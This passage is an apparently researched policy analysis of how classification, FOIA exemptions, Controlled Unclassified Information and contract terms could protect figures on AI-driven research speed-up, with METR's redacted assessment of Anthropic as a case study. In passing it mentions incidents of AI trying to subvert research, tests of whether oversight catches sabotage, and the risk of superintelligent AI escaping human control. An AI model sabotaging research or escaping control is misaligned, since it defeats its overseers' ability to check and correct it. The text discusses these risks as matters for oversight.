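# Controls short of classification for sensitive information about AI progress

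## What classification does and what lies below it

AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments that help build the next models, and each company is best placed to measure how much this speeds up its research. *Progress information* means non-public facts about how fast AI is improving and how much of the research AI does. Some of it is *progress metrics*, which are figures such as a growth rate or the split of computing power between projects. The rest is *method detail*, which is information on how the company achieved a gain, such as a training recipe that a rival could copy.

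Suppose a company learns that AI is sharply speeding up its research. It would have to decide whom to tell and how to keep the news from rivals. Officials would want to know early, because a faster pace leaves them less time to prepare. Outside researchers would need the information to check whether safety work is keeping up. But a competitor or a foreign intelligence service could also use it.

Classification is the best-known American way to keep sensitive information about AI progress from a foreign power. It marks government information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret and limits it to people with clearances. Weaker limits on sharing, some legal and some contractual, can be called *intermediate controls*. They include the handling rules for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), the special rules for unclassified nuclear information, and export law, which the government used against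 the AI company Anthropic in June 2026. They also include confidential reports to regulators, closed groups in which firms exchange warnings, and agreements to delay publication.

These controls differ a good deal, and five questions bring the differences out:

1. What triggers the control?
2. Whom does it bind?
3. Who may see the information?
4. What is the penalty for a breach?
5. How does the control end?

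### Classification under Executive Order 13526

The general classification system rests on *Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009 and which the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials with written authority may make the initial decision to classify information. The information must belong to the government, in a sense explained below, and fall into one of eight categories. One of these is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", which could easily include information about AI progress.

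Before classifying information, the official must also determine that disclosure is reasonably likely to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe that damage. "Damage" justifies the Confidential level, "serious damage" justifies Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" justifies Top Secret. Under the order, the official must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so.

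A person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a *need to know*. The order defines a need to know as a finding by the executive branch that the person requires the information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". An independent researcher who wants to check a company's safety claims for the public's benefit does not meet this condition, however trustworthy she is. The same is true of most of the company's customers and investors, and of most scientists elsewhere who might spot a mistake.

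The order itself sets workplace penalties for breaches: reprimand, suspension without pay, removal, and loss of access. They apply to federal employees, contractors, licensees and grantees who disclose classified information knowingly, willfully or negligently. Prison sentences come from other laws. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of ways to restrict dangerous AI, identifies the Espionage Act as the usual basis for prosecuting leaks. It adds that officials often prefer to deal with leaks quietly, because a trial may expose more secrets than the leak did.

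Classification is supposed to end on a date or at an event that the official sets. The default is ten years and the normal maximum is twenty-five. Ten years is a very long time in AI research, but an event could come sooner. For example, a growth rate could in principle be declassified on the day the company releases the model it describes.

The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. These rules matter for AI because a figure that would help a rival may also show that a company or an agency ignored a danger. People with authorized access may challenge a classification and appeal to an interagency panel, and officials who classify improperly face the same sanctions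 as those who leak. But the rules are hard to enforce from outside, because people without access usually have no way of knowing that there is anything to challenge, and the order creates no rights that a court can enforce.

### Private research and the two exceptions

Classification does not apply to most of what an AI company knows, because the order covers only information "owned by, produced by or for, or … under the control of" the government. If a company measures its own research speed, on its own computers and for its own purposes, no official can classify the result, however damaging its release might be.

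By contrast, a contractor who produces information for an agency and believes it needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The government can also classify what it finds out for itself, including the results of its own tests on private AI models. In June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on AI innovation and security. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, the order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.

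If a company gives a progress metric to an agency, the agency's memo about the metric is government information, and an official may classify it if it passes the harm test. It is much less clear that classifying the memo affects the figure in the company's own files. The answer depends on the meaning of "control", which Executive Order 13526 does not define.

Two statutes do allow the government to impose secrecy on work it neither owns nor paid for. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created the category *Restricted Data* for information about nuclear weapons and the making and use of nuclear fuel. Lawyers call it "born secret" because it is secret as soon as someone thinks of it, without an official having to decide so. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office order an inventor to keep an invention secret.

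| Question | Restricted Data | Invention secrecy order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The subject alone: atomic weapons, production of special nuclear material, or its use to produce energy | A patent application, plus an agency's opinion that publication would harm national security |
| Who is bound | Anyone, in or out of government | The applicant, and anyone else who knows of the order |
| Who may see it | People with the required clearance and a need for the data | People whom the Patent Office permits |
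| Penalty | Up to life in prison for disclosure meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation | Loss of the patent claim; up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine |
| End | When the government removes the data from the category; no set date | After one year unless the agency renews it, with longer terms in war or national emergency |

The government has tested the first of these powers against the press only once. Mark and Scher recount that in 1979 a federal court in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published the material, so no higher court ruled on whether born secrecy is constitutional.

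The Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act do little to protect information about AI progress. The Atomic Energy Act's Restricted Data category covers only nuclear information. An invention secrecy order could cover details of a method, but only if the company applies for a patent, and a company that wants to keep a training recipe from its rivals can choose not to apply. An order could not cover a growth rate, because a growth rate is not an invention.

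### The Freedom of Information Act

A company can keep its progress information to itself, and classification rarely applies to it. But if the company reports that information to the government, the report becomes a federal record, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives any person a right, enforceable in court, to request federal records. Nine exemptions limit that right, and four of them are relevant to AI.

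Exemption 1 protects classified information. The statutory text, as reproduced in *Nine Exemptions*, a page from the federal alcohol and tobacco bureau (TTB), requires that the information be "in fact properly classified", so a judge can check whether the classification was proper. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency classify a document even after someone has requested it, provided that a senior official takes part personally and goes document by document. If the existence of a record is itself classified, the agency may refuse to say whether it has the record.

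FOIA's Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, if that statute gives the agency no choice about withholding it or sets particular criteria for doing so. Congress could therefore shield AI companies' reports by passing such a law. Since 2009, any new law of this kind has had to cite Exemption 3 explicitly.

Exemption 8 protects reports on the examination, operation or condition of financial institutions that a regulator prepares or uses. No equivalent exemption covers AI companies.

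That leaves Exemption 4, which most AI companies would have to rely on today. It covers trade secrets and commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential". Until 2019, a business usually had to show that releasing information it was required to give the government would cause it substantial competitive harm, or would make such information harder for the government to get in future. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* describes the case that changed this. A newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country took in food stamps. A trial court found the predictions of competitive harm speculative and ordered release, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, holding that "confidential" has its ordinary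 meaning of private or secret. Information qualifies at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance that it will stay private.

The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary. The Department of Justice tells agencies to look for one anyway, and says it can be express, as in a regulation or a letter, or implied by an agency's long practice. If an agency announces beforehand that it will publish what companies send in, the information is not protected when the agency receives it.

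A company is thus in a strong position if it guards its speed-up figure and hands it over under a written promise of secrecy, and in a weak one if it has quoted the figure to investors. Its position also depends on whether the information is a metric or a method. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. limits "trade secrets" to things like plans, formulas and processes with a direct link to production. When a safety group sought data on car airbags, the court refused trade secret status to facts about the airbags' features and performance. A training recipe looks like a process, but a growth rate looks more like an airbag's performance and would have to qualify as "commercial" information instead.

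Such information would probably count as commercial. The same court once accepted that safety reports from a nonprofit nuclear institute were commercial because their release could affect the fortunes of the power companies behind it. But in 2023 it held that information must be commercial in itself, and that the commercial consequences of disclosing it are not enough. A company's division of computing power between products and research seems to meet that test easily. An estimate of how soon its models could do research unaided, prepared only for a safety regulator, is more open to argument.

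Even a successful exemption only lets the agency refuse a request. It does not require the company, its staff, or a rival who already has the figure to keep it secret.

The public, on the other hand, may get very little from a right to ask. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would use it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy filed a FOIA request and sued (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

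### Proposals for state-enforced secrecy

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that leaving private AI research outside the secrecy system is a mistake, mainly because of Chinese espionage. He is a political scientist who has written at length on the harms of excessive government secrecy, so he is an unexpected advocate of more. He argues that commercial firms cannot defend themselves against a determined state, and that transparency rules, whatever their other merits, do nothing to stop theft. He would leave low-risk models mostly alone. For intermediate ones, he proposes safety evaluations and mandatory transparency, together with "state-enforced secrecy" for the most sensitive assets, such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and new algorithms. For the riskiest, he wants a new classification system, with government vetting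 and clearances for staff. The secrets he names are all models or ways of building them, and do not include progress metrics.

Mark and Scher examine a broader scheme, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, in which agencies could classify kinds of AI research even when it is done outside government. Their reasons include keeping dangerous methods from malicious actors, keeping intellectual property from rival states, and reducing the risk that a superintelligent system escapes human control. They call the policy sound but do not say it should come first. They think it would need a new act of Congress and face a serious First Amendment challenge.

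The government has moved furthest on codebreaking. In 2026, AI companies told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause, and *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. In December, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, said the NSA was also considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic research, and a first look for the agency at any significant finding.

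Cryptology is one of the eight categories in Executive Order 13526. But the research belongs to the companies, so the order by itself gives the NSA no power over it. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or how anyone would impose them. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not. Critics of the agency in Geo News also worry that some cryptographers who are not American could find their own results classified and lose the right to read them.

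## Which facts about AI research speed are sensitive

The secrets that Arnold and the NSA want to protect are mostly methods. A company would hide the details of a method because a rival who obtains a training recipe can benefit from it without paying for the failed experiments that came before it.

The harm from releasing a progress metric is less direct. Suppose a rival learns that a company's models are improving twice as fast as they did last year. The rival can't use that number to train a better model, but it might conclude that it is falling behind and then spend more, try to hire the company's researchers, or try to steal the training recipe. For any fact about research speed, it helps to ask what a rival could do with it. If the fact would let a rival build the same thing, it is effectively a method detail, even if it is a number.

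### Fourteen metrics and their sensitivity

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI companies have automated their research and whether human oversight is keeping up. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from daily operations and four from records of how the company is organized. The paper also rates how sensitive each metric is:

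| Sensitivity | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Low | AI scores on research tasks; staff views on how much AI speeds them up |
| Low to moderate | AI compared with humans and with mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behavior; gains in computing efficiency; how researchers spend their time |
| Moderate | Computing costs as a share of research spending |
| Moderate to high | Defects in AI-generated work; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research; headcount and performance of researchers; lists of what AI may do without human approval |
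| High | AI's part in high-stakes decisions; how the company divides its computing power |

The experimental metrics are near the top of the table because companies already publish many such results, at least when they are flattering. The greater danger with these metrics is that a company will leave out the bad results. Of the two surveys, the one on staff opinions about their own productivity is too subjective to help a competitor much, but the one on how AI shapes decisions about training runs and deployment would probably expose the company's strategy. The sensitivity of the operational and organizational metrics depends largely on how detailed they are. A statement that AI cannot change production code unaided reveals little, while a full list of permissions could show an attacker what to target.

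Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide totals, and name four promising candidates:

- **AI's part in high-stakes decisions**, because it reveals how the company makes decisions and what it plans.
- **Subversion incidents**, because they could expose specific weaknesses and damage confidence in the company's products.
- **The division of computing power**, because it shows a company's resources relative to its competitors and how productive its research is. Many leading companies stopped disclosing the computing power behind their main training runs in 2024.
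- **Computing costs as a share of research spending**, because it shows the basic structure of the budget, though not any technique.

The fourth is a slightly odd choice, since the paper rates it below headcount, defects and permission lists, none of which is among the four. But it is easy to calculate from accounts that companies already keep, and a rising share could be a sign that machines are replacing researchers.

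Only some of these reasons concern rivals. Chan and colleagues also count poor results on misalignment as sensitive because they could reflect badly on a company's products, and strong results for AI working alone because they could stir public fears about unemployment. A company might understandably keep quiet for these reasons, but a government designing a legal control should give them little weight. Officials may not classify information to prevent embarrassment, so it would be strange for a weaker control to protect companies from it.

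### The case for publishing most of it

In an August 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank known as IFP, took a more open line. It set out five categories of information that policymakers and the public need:

1. General AI capabilities and the science of AI, including how much each ingredient of training contributes to progress and the best way to divide computing power.
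2. Capabilities that matter for automating AI research, such as writing code, generating ideas and managing projects.
3. What each company is doing to automate its research, including staffing, the tasks it delegates to AI, its rate of progress and its actual use of computing power.
4. How companies manage the risks, and what incidents have occurred.
5. The documents that describe how companies intend their models to behave.

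IFP recommends making most of this public. It thinks most or all leading companies in the United States and China probably know the industry-level technical facts already, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. Facts about a particular company may well be news to its rivals, but IFP argues that the public interest in them outweighs commercial sensitivity. It also points out that openness used to be normal. In 2020, for example, OpenAI published the architecture, data and training recipe of GPT-3.

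IFP accepts that some particularly sensitive information may be suitable only for the US government, and that details of a cutting-edge breakthrough may be better kept from the public, especially if foreign companies have nothing comparable. It also doesn't want the law to force companies to publish the first three categories. It would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the behavior documents. Pending bills already cover some of these.

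Chan and colleagues and IFP therefore disagree about disclosing how companies divide their computing power. Chan and colleagues consider it one of the two most sensitive metrics and a candidate for confidential reporting, while IFP wants companies to publish it, broken down by stage of training. IFP's argument that rivals already know is plausible for general scaling trends, although IFP gives no evidence for it. The argument cannot apply to a company's own current allocation, so the case for publishing that has to rest on public interest alone. Some items on IFP's list, such as the data that companies use to train their models, are much closer to method details than to metrics.

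### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic had to decide what to release when it gave access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

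The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, computing power, headcount and AI use. Some of the scores were for unreleased Anthropic models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to try those models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team shared this view. They also said a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

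The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. METR estimated that this index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR suggested that this drop may occur because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

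It is harder to judge how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause, but it thought other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

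These figures matter for oversight because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold based on them. The company must treat its progress as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects a pace twice as fast as before and AI is plausibly the cause. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below twofold. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under twofold and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. An outsider without the internal figures could not have made that criticism with any confidence.

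### What Anthropic redacted

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help other developers move faster.

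METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The evidence it had seen but could not describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. METR said that the table and its notes elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions, but admitted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

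Such a table is more useful than blacked-out text because readers can tell which conclusions rest on hidden evidence, though they still cannot test those conclusions. METR said the result left people relying on its judgment more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

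His argument is convincing for details of how Anthropic overcame a bottleneck. It is less clearly convincing for estimates of algorithmic progress, which may not reveal any technique. Anthropic released one progress metric, the overall growth rate, but withheld others, so it did not simply release metrics and withhold methods. Withholding those figures might be justified if they broke progress down by technique or stage of training, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether they did.

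METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This left a different kind of gap in the assessment, which redaction rules and disclosure rights cannot fill because METR never obtained the figure.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

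### Where the distinction breaks down

**A growth rate can show that a breakthrough exists.** A rival who learns that a company has doubled its pace of research without using computing power any faster knows that the company has made a breakthrough, and may be able to work out what kind. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much an outsider can infer. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

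Cotra treats progress as the product of training compute and better software. Suppose software improved at rate *s* and training compute grew at rate *c*, so overall progress ran at *s* + *c*. If the overall rate doubles and *c* stays the same, software must improve at 2*s* + *c*, which is 2.5 times its old rate if *c* was half of *s* and 3 times if the two were equal. She allows a range of 2 to 3.

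Better software depends on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the boost to labor is the square of the boost to software, or about 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she suggests that AI may now be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. She calls this estimate very uncertain, but it is close to the staff's guess of 12 times.

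A rival could infer from one public number that AI assistance is probably much more valuable than it would seem from the number alone, and might move people and money into it. The rival still wouldn't know how to get the same result. In Anthropic's case, even the general direction was already known, because every leading lab was trying to automate its research. A sudden jump that nobody could explain by known methods would be more sensitive, because learning that there was something to find might be very valuable to a competitor.

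**A compute split can hint at how a company trains its models.** Imagine that a company moves a third of its training compute from pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, to reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error. A competitor who sees the change learns where the company expects the best returns, which may have taken months of expensive experiments to establish. A two-way split between safety and capabilities would reveal far less, and it is the split an overseer most needs. A rule could therefore treat the two differently, protecting the detailed breakdown while allowing disclosure of the coarse one.

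**A figure can move share prices.** In early November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. An investor who knew this early could have profited without understanding how the models work. Secrecy is a poor remedy because it leaves insiders with the advantage. The usual remedy is to tell all investors at the same time, though this weakens the company's claim to confidentiality under FOIA.

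### Can a bare number make a race worse?

Even a number that reveals no method may be worth withholding, because companies decide how much risk to take partly by guessing how close their rivals are. If a lab's managers learn that a competitor has doubled its pace, they have a reason to shorten safety tests and hand more of their research to AI. Investors have a reason to fund this, and a foreign government may step up its spying. The competitor then sees its lead shrinking and takes the same risks.

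METR's number changed minds. Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and Mowshowitz wrote that it led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. The number also spread without its caveats. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the pace at around twice that of a year earlier, without giving a range or mentioning well-specified tasks.

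But the people best placed to race probably learned the least from METR's result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Mowshowitz was unsurprised by the result because the companies had been saying so for some time. Rival labs can also measure the effect of AI on their own research, and if they don't have a competitor's figure, they will guess, perhaps too high.

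The number is also useful to people who want to slow the race. Amodei gave his warning as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. IFP proposes thresholds beyond which companies would have incentives to move resources from risky automation to safety or to wider use of existing AI. Setting such thresholds, or noticing that a company had crossed one, would probably require figures for the speed of research.

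The case for publication seems much stronger for a figure like METR's, which confirmed what the industry already suspected. The racing argument has more force for a sudden, unexpected jump at one company. In that case, a short delay in which only the government knows might allow time to prepare, but the delay could not safely be long, because a model can help build its successor while it is still secret. Brinsa points out that oversight either happens or fails to happen in the time between an internal advance and its disclosure.

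## How Controlled Unclassified Information works

To keep knowledge of a sudden jump in AI progress within the government, even briefly, officials need a way to protect information they have not classified. For decades, federal agencies did this with their own labels, such as "for official use only" and "sensitive but unclassified". Agencies used some labels because a law required them and others because staff saw a need. In 2009, an interagency task force found more than 100 such labels, many with no clear public definition, according to the Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*.

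President Obama replaced the old labels in November 2010 with a single program, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). In Executive Order 13556 (Federal Register, *Controlled Unclassified Information*, 2010), he called them a "confusing patchwork" that had obstructed sharing within the government. The order put the National Archives in charge of the program, and the Archives' Information Security Oversight Office issued the detailed rules, 32 CFR Part 2002 (Federal Register, *Controlled Unclassified Information*, 2016).

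### From category to decontrol

Under the federal regulation *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (eCFR, 2016, Part 2002), officials can control unclassified information only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or specifically permits it. An agency head's general power to run the agency is not enough. The National Archives lists the approved categories in a public registry, with the legal basis for each, and agencies may not use any others. Because a government-wide policy is a sufficient basis, the executive branch could probably create a category for AI progress information without going to Congress.

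Once a category exists, an official decides that a document falls within it. The official puts a banner reading "CUI" or "CONTROLLED" on the document and names the responsible agency on the first page. The rules encourage officials to mark each section separately but don't require it, so a reader may be unable to tell which figure in a long report is sensitive. Executive Order 13556 bars officials from designating information if there is significant doubt about whether it qualifies. Officials also may not use a mark to hide illegality, negligence or embarrassing facts.

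People who hold CUI may share it for a *lawful government purpose*. This means any activity that the US government authorizes or recognizes as within its own legal authority, or within that of bodies outside the executive branch, such as local police. The recipient does not need a security clearance, and agencies are supposed to allow access unless a law or an approved limit prevents it. An agency could therefore give a university team a progress metric that it had asked the team to check. A researcher who wanted the metric for her own investigation would still have to persuade an agency that her work served such a purpose.

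The last step is *decontrol*. Agencies should lift the control as soon as practicable and, where feasible, must mark the document from the start with a date or event that ends it. Any holder must be able to foresee the event and verify that it has happened. "When the company releases this model" would qualify, but "when competitors have caught up" would not. Unlike classification, the control does not end after ten years by default. It still applies after a leak. Decontrol alone does not authorize anyone to publish the information.

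### Basic, Specified and NOFORN

*CUI Basic* is the default form. The law behind the category calls for protection without specifying how, so the uniform rules in Part 2002 apply. With *CUI Specified*, the law sets at least some of the handling rules, which may be stricter than the Basic rules or just different. For example, if Congress passed an AI reporting law that named the officials and outside experts who may see companies' progress metrics, those metrics would be CUI Specified, and the Basic rules would cover anything the law did not.

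An agency can also add a limit on sharing from the registry's approved list. The best-known is NOFORN, short for "no foreign dissemination", which forbids sharing with foreign governments, foreign organizations and anyone who is not a US citizen. Other limits restrict a document to federal employees, or to federal employees and contractors. Only the agency that designated the information may add a limit, and it should not add one if it still has significant doubt after checking its own policy.

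NOFORN is the part of the CUI system most directly aimed at foreign rivals, but it is imprecise when applied to AI. It would exclude a Canadian researcher at an American lab as well as an official in Beijing, and it would stop an agency from showing the figure to an allied government's AI experts.

### How contracts bind companies

Part 2002 applies directly only to executive agencies. It applies to a company through an agreement, such as a contract, grant, license or information-sharing arrangement. When feasible, agencies should make an agreement before sharing CUI outside the government. Without one, an agency can only tell the recipient that the government strongly encourages it to protect the information.

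The agreement normally requires the company to follow *NIST SP 800-171*, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for non-government computer systems. The law firm Mayer Brown's guide *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) explains that defense contracts use Revision 2, which has 110 requirements in 14 groups. Revision 3, from 2024, has 17 groups and adds subjects such as software inventories. Part 2002 still refers to the original 2015 edition.

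The contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012 requires defense contractors to meet the standard and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The Pentagon has imposed requirements based on the standard since 2017, and it created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors comply. According to the Federal Register (2025), the rule establishing CMMC took effect in December 2024. Phase 1, in which contractors assess themselves, began in November 2025. Phase 2 would have required certification by outside assessors from November 10, 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on July 13. Contractors must still protect CUI. The office of the Pentagon's chief information officer (DoD CIO) says the department will meanwhile rely on self-assessments and a few government assessments.

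Civilian contracts have no equivalent government-wide clause yet. The FAR Council, which writes the government's general purchasing rules, proposed one in January 2025 and a revised version in June 2026. The revised rule would:

- require contractors to meet Revision 3 of the standard;
- give them 72 hours to report an incident, where the first version gave them eight;
- pass the same duties on to subcontractors that handle CUI;
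- make each agency fill in a form listing the CUI that a contract involves.

The proposed rule would cover commercial services but exempt off-the-shelf products. An AI company that did custom work for an agency would probably come under it, while one that sold only a standard product might not. Starks (2026) reported in October, in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*, that procurement lawyers thought the final rule could arrive by the end of 2026 and would probably arrive before President Trump leaves office. Some agencies are acting before the rule is final. JD Supra's *New GSA Guidance on Protecting CUI in Contractor Systems* describes a 2026 guide on the subject from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government.

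Part 2002 sets no fines or prison terms, although the law behind a category may. A contractor that fails to protect CUI could lose its contract or be barred from future ones. If it misrepresented its security to the government, it may also have to pay under the False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the government. Mayer Brown notes that false statements about compliance with the NIST standard have often led to investigations and settlements.

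### The same figure in three places

CUI is information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf. Information in a company's own systems does not qualify unless it came from an agency or the company created or held it for one. An AI company's own research results therefore fall outside the program, however sensitive they are.

Suppose a lab finds that AI has tripled the speed of its research. The figure appears in an internal memo, a voluntary report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models), and a study that an agency has paid the lab to do.

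| Where the figure appears | Does CUI apply? | Likely category | May the lab publish its own copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal memo | No | None | Yes |
| Report to CAISI | To CAISI's copy, if a category fits | General Proprietary Business Information | Yes, unless it has agreed otherwise |
| Study under a federal contract | Yes, if a category fits | General Proprietary Business Information, or Controlled Technical Information for some defense work | Not without the agency's approval |

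The CUI program does not cover the memo, even if the lab holds defense contracts for other work. The lab's confidentiality agreements or securities law might still limit what it can publish.

**CAISI's copy** is information the government possesses. The registry's category for proprietary business information includes a company's research and development. A likely legal basis for controlling the figure is the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential data without legal authorization.

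The lab's original should not become CUI because the lab has sent CAISI a copy. A lawyer could argue the opposite, since the exclusion does not cover information that an agency has "possessed", and CAISI now possesses the figure. But that reading would let the government gain control of a company's own records by receiving a copy of them. It would also make little practical difference, because Part 2002 binds companies only through agreements, so the lab's terms with CAISI matter more than the CUI mark. If CAISI sends back its own analysis under an agreement that covers CUI, the lab must protect that analysis but can still publish its original figure. Once the lab publishes the figure, CAISI has little reason to keep controlling its copy.

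**The contract study** is different because the lab produced the figure for the government, but information produced under a contract is CUI only if it fits a category. Controlled Technical Information covers technical information with a military or space application. A training method developed for a weapons program could qualify, but a general speed-up figure probably would not. The figure might still count as proprietary business information. That control would largely protect the lab, so the agency would have little reason to refuse if the lab asked to publish.

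The lab may need permission to publish even if the information fits no CUI category, because many defense contracts include a separate clause that requires the government's approval before a contractor releases unclassified information about the work. If the lab had already measured the speed-up for its own purposes, however, the earlier memo would remain free of these restrictions. The lab would need records showing that the memo came first, because the same number could be controlled in a file produced under the contract.

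Taking a federal contract may also affect what Congress can learn. Under Executive Order 13556, a CUI designation has no bearing on disclosures to Congress, and agencies may give Congress CUI without first signing an agreement. But a November 2026 order requires contractors to report requests from Congress and withhold whatever the administration considers privileged (Wakeman 2026, *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*). Contractors that refuse risk losing their contracts. Congress could therefore find it harder to get the study from the lab than to get the memo.

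The government could try to cover more information about AI progress by putting stricter terms in its contracts with AI companies. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examine a security program based on federal purchasing. They point out that it would apply only to developers that choose to do business with the government, and that very strict requirements could deter them. A secrecy clause covering a lab's own research would probably have the same problem, since the labs with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to refuse the contract.

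### Why a CUI mark does not defeat a FOIA request

If a journalist requests the lab's report from CAISI under FOIA, CAISI cannot refuse just because the report has a CUI mark. Exemption 1 covers only classified information, and Exemption 3 requires a statute, whereas the CUI program is based on an executive order and a regulation. Under Part 2002, agencies must decide each request on the content of the record and the exemptions in the Act, whether or not the record is marked. For the speed-up figure, the relevant exemption is probably Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information.

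Sometimes the statute behind a CUI category also satisfies FOIA Exemption 3. The agency may then withhold the record under that statute, whether or not the record is marked as CUI. The marking also doesn't determine whether a whistleblower may lawfully disclose the information.

Because CUI and FOIA are separate, an agency may release a controlled document to a requester and still have to control its own copy. A FOIA release does not automatically count as release to the public, so CAISI's staff could have to keep protecting a figure that a journalist had already published.

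### Confusion, cost and attempts at reform

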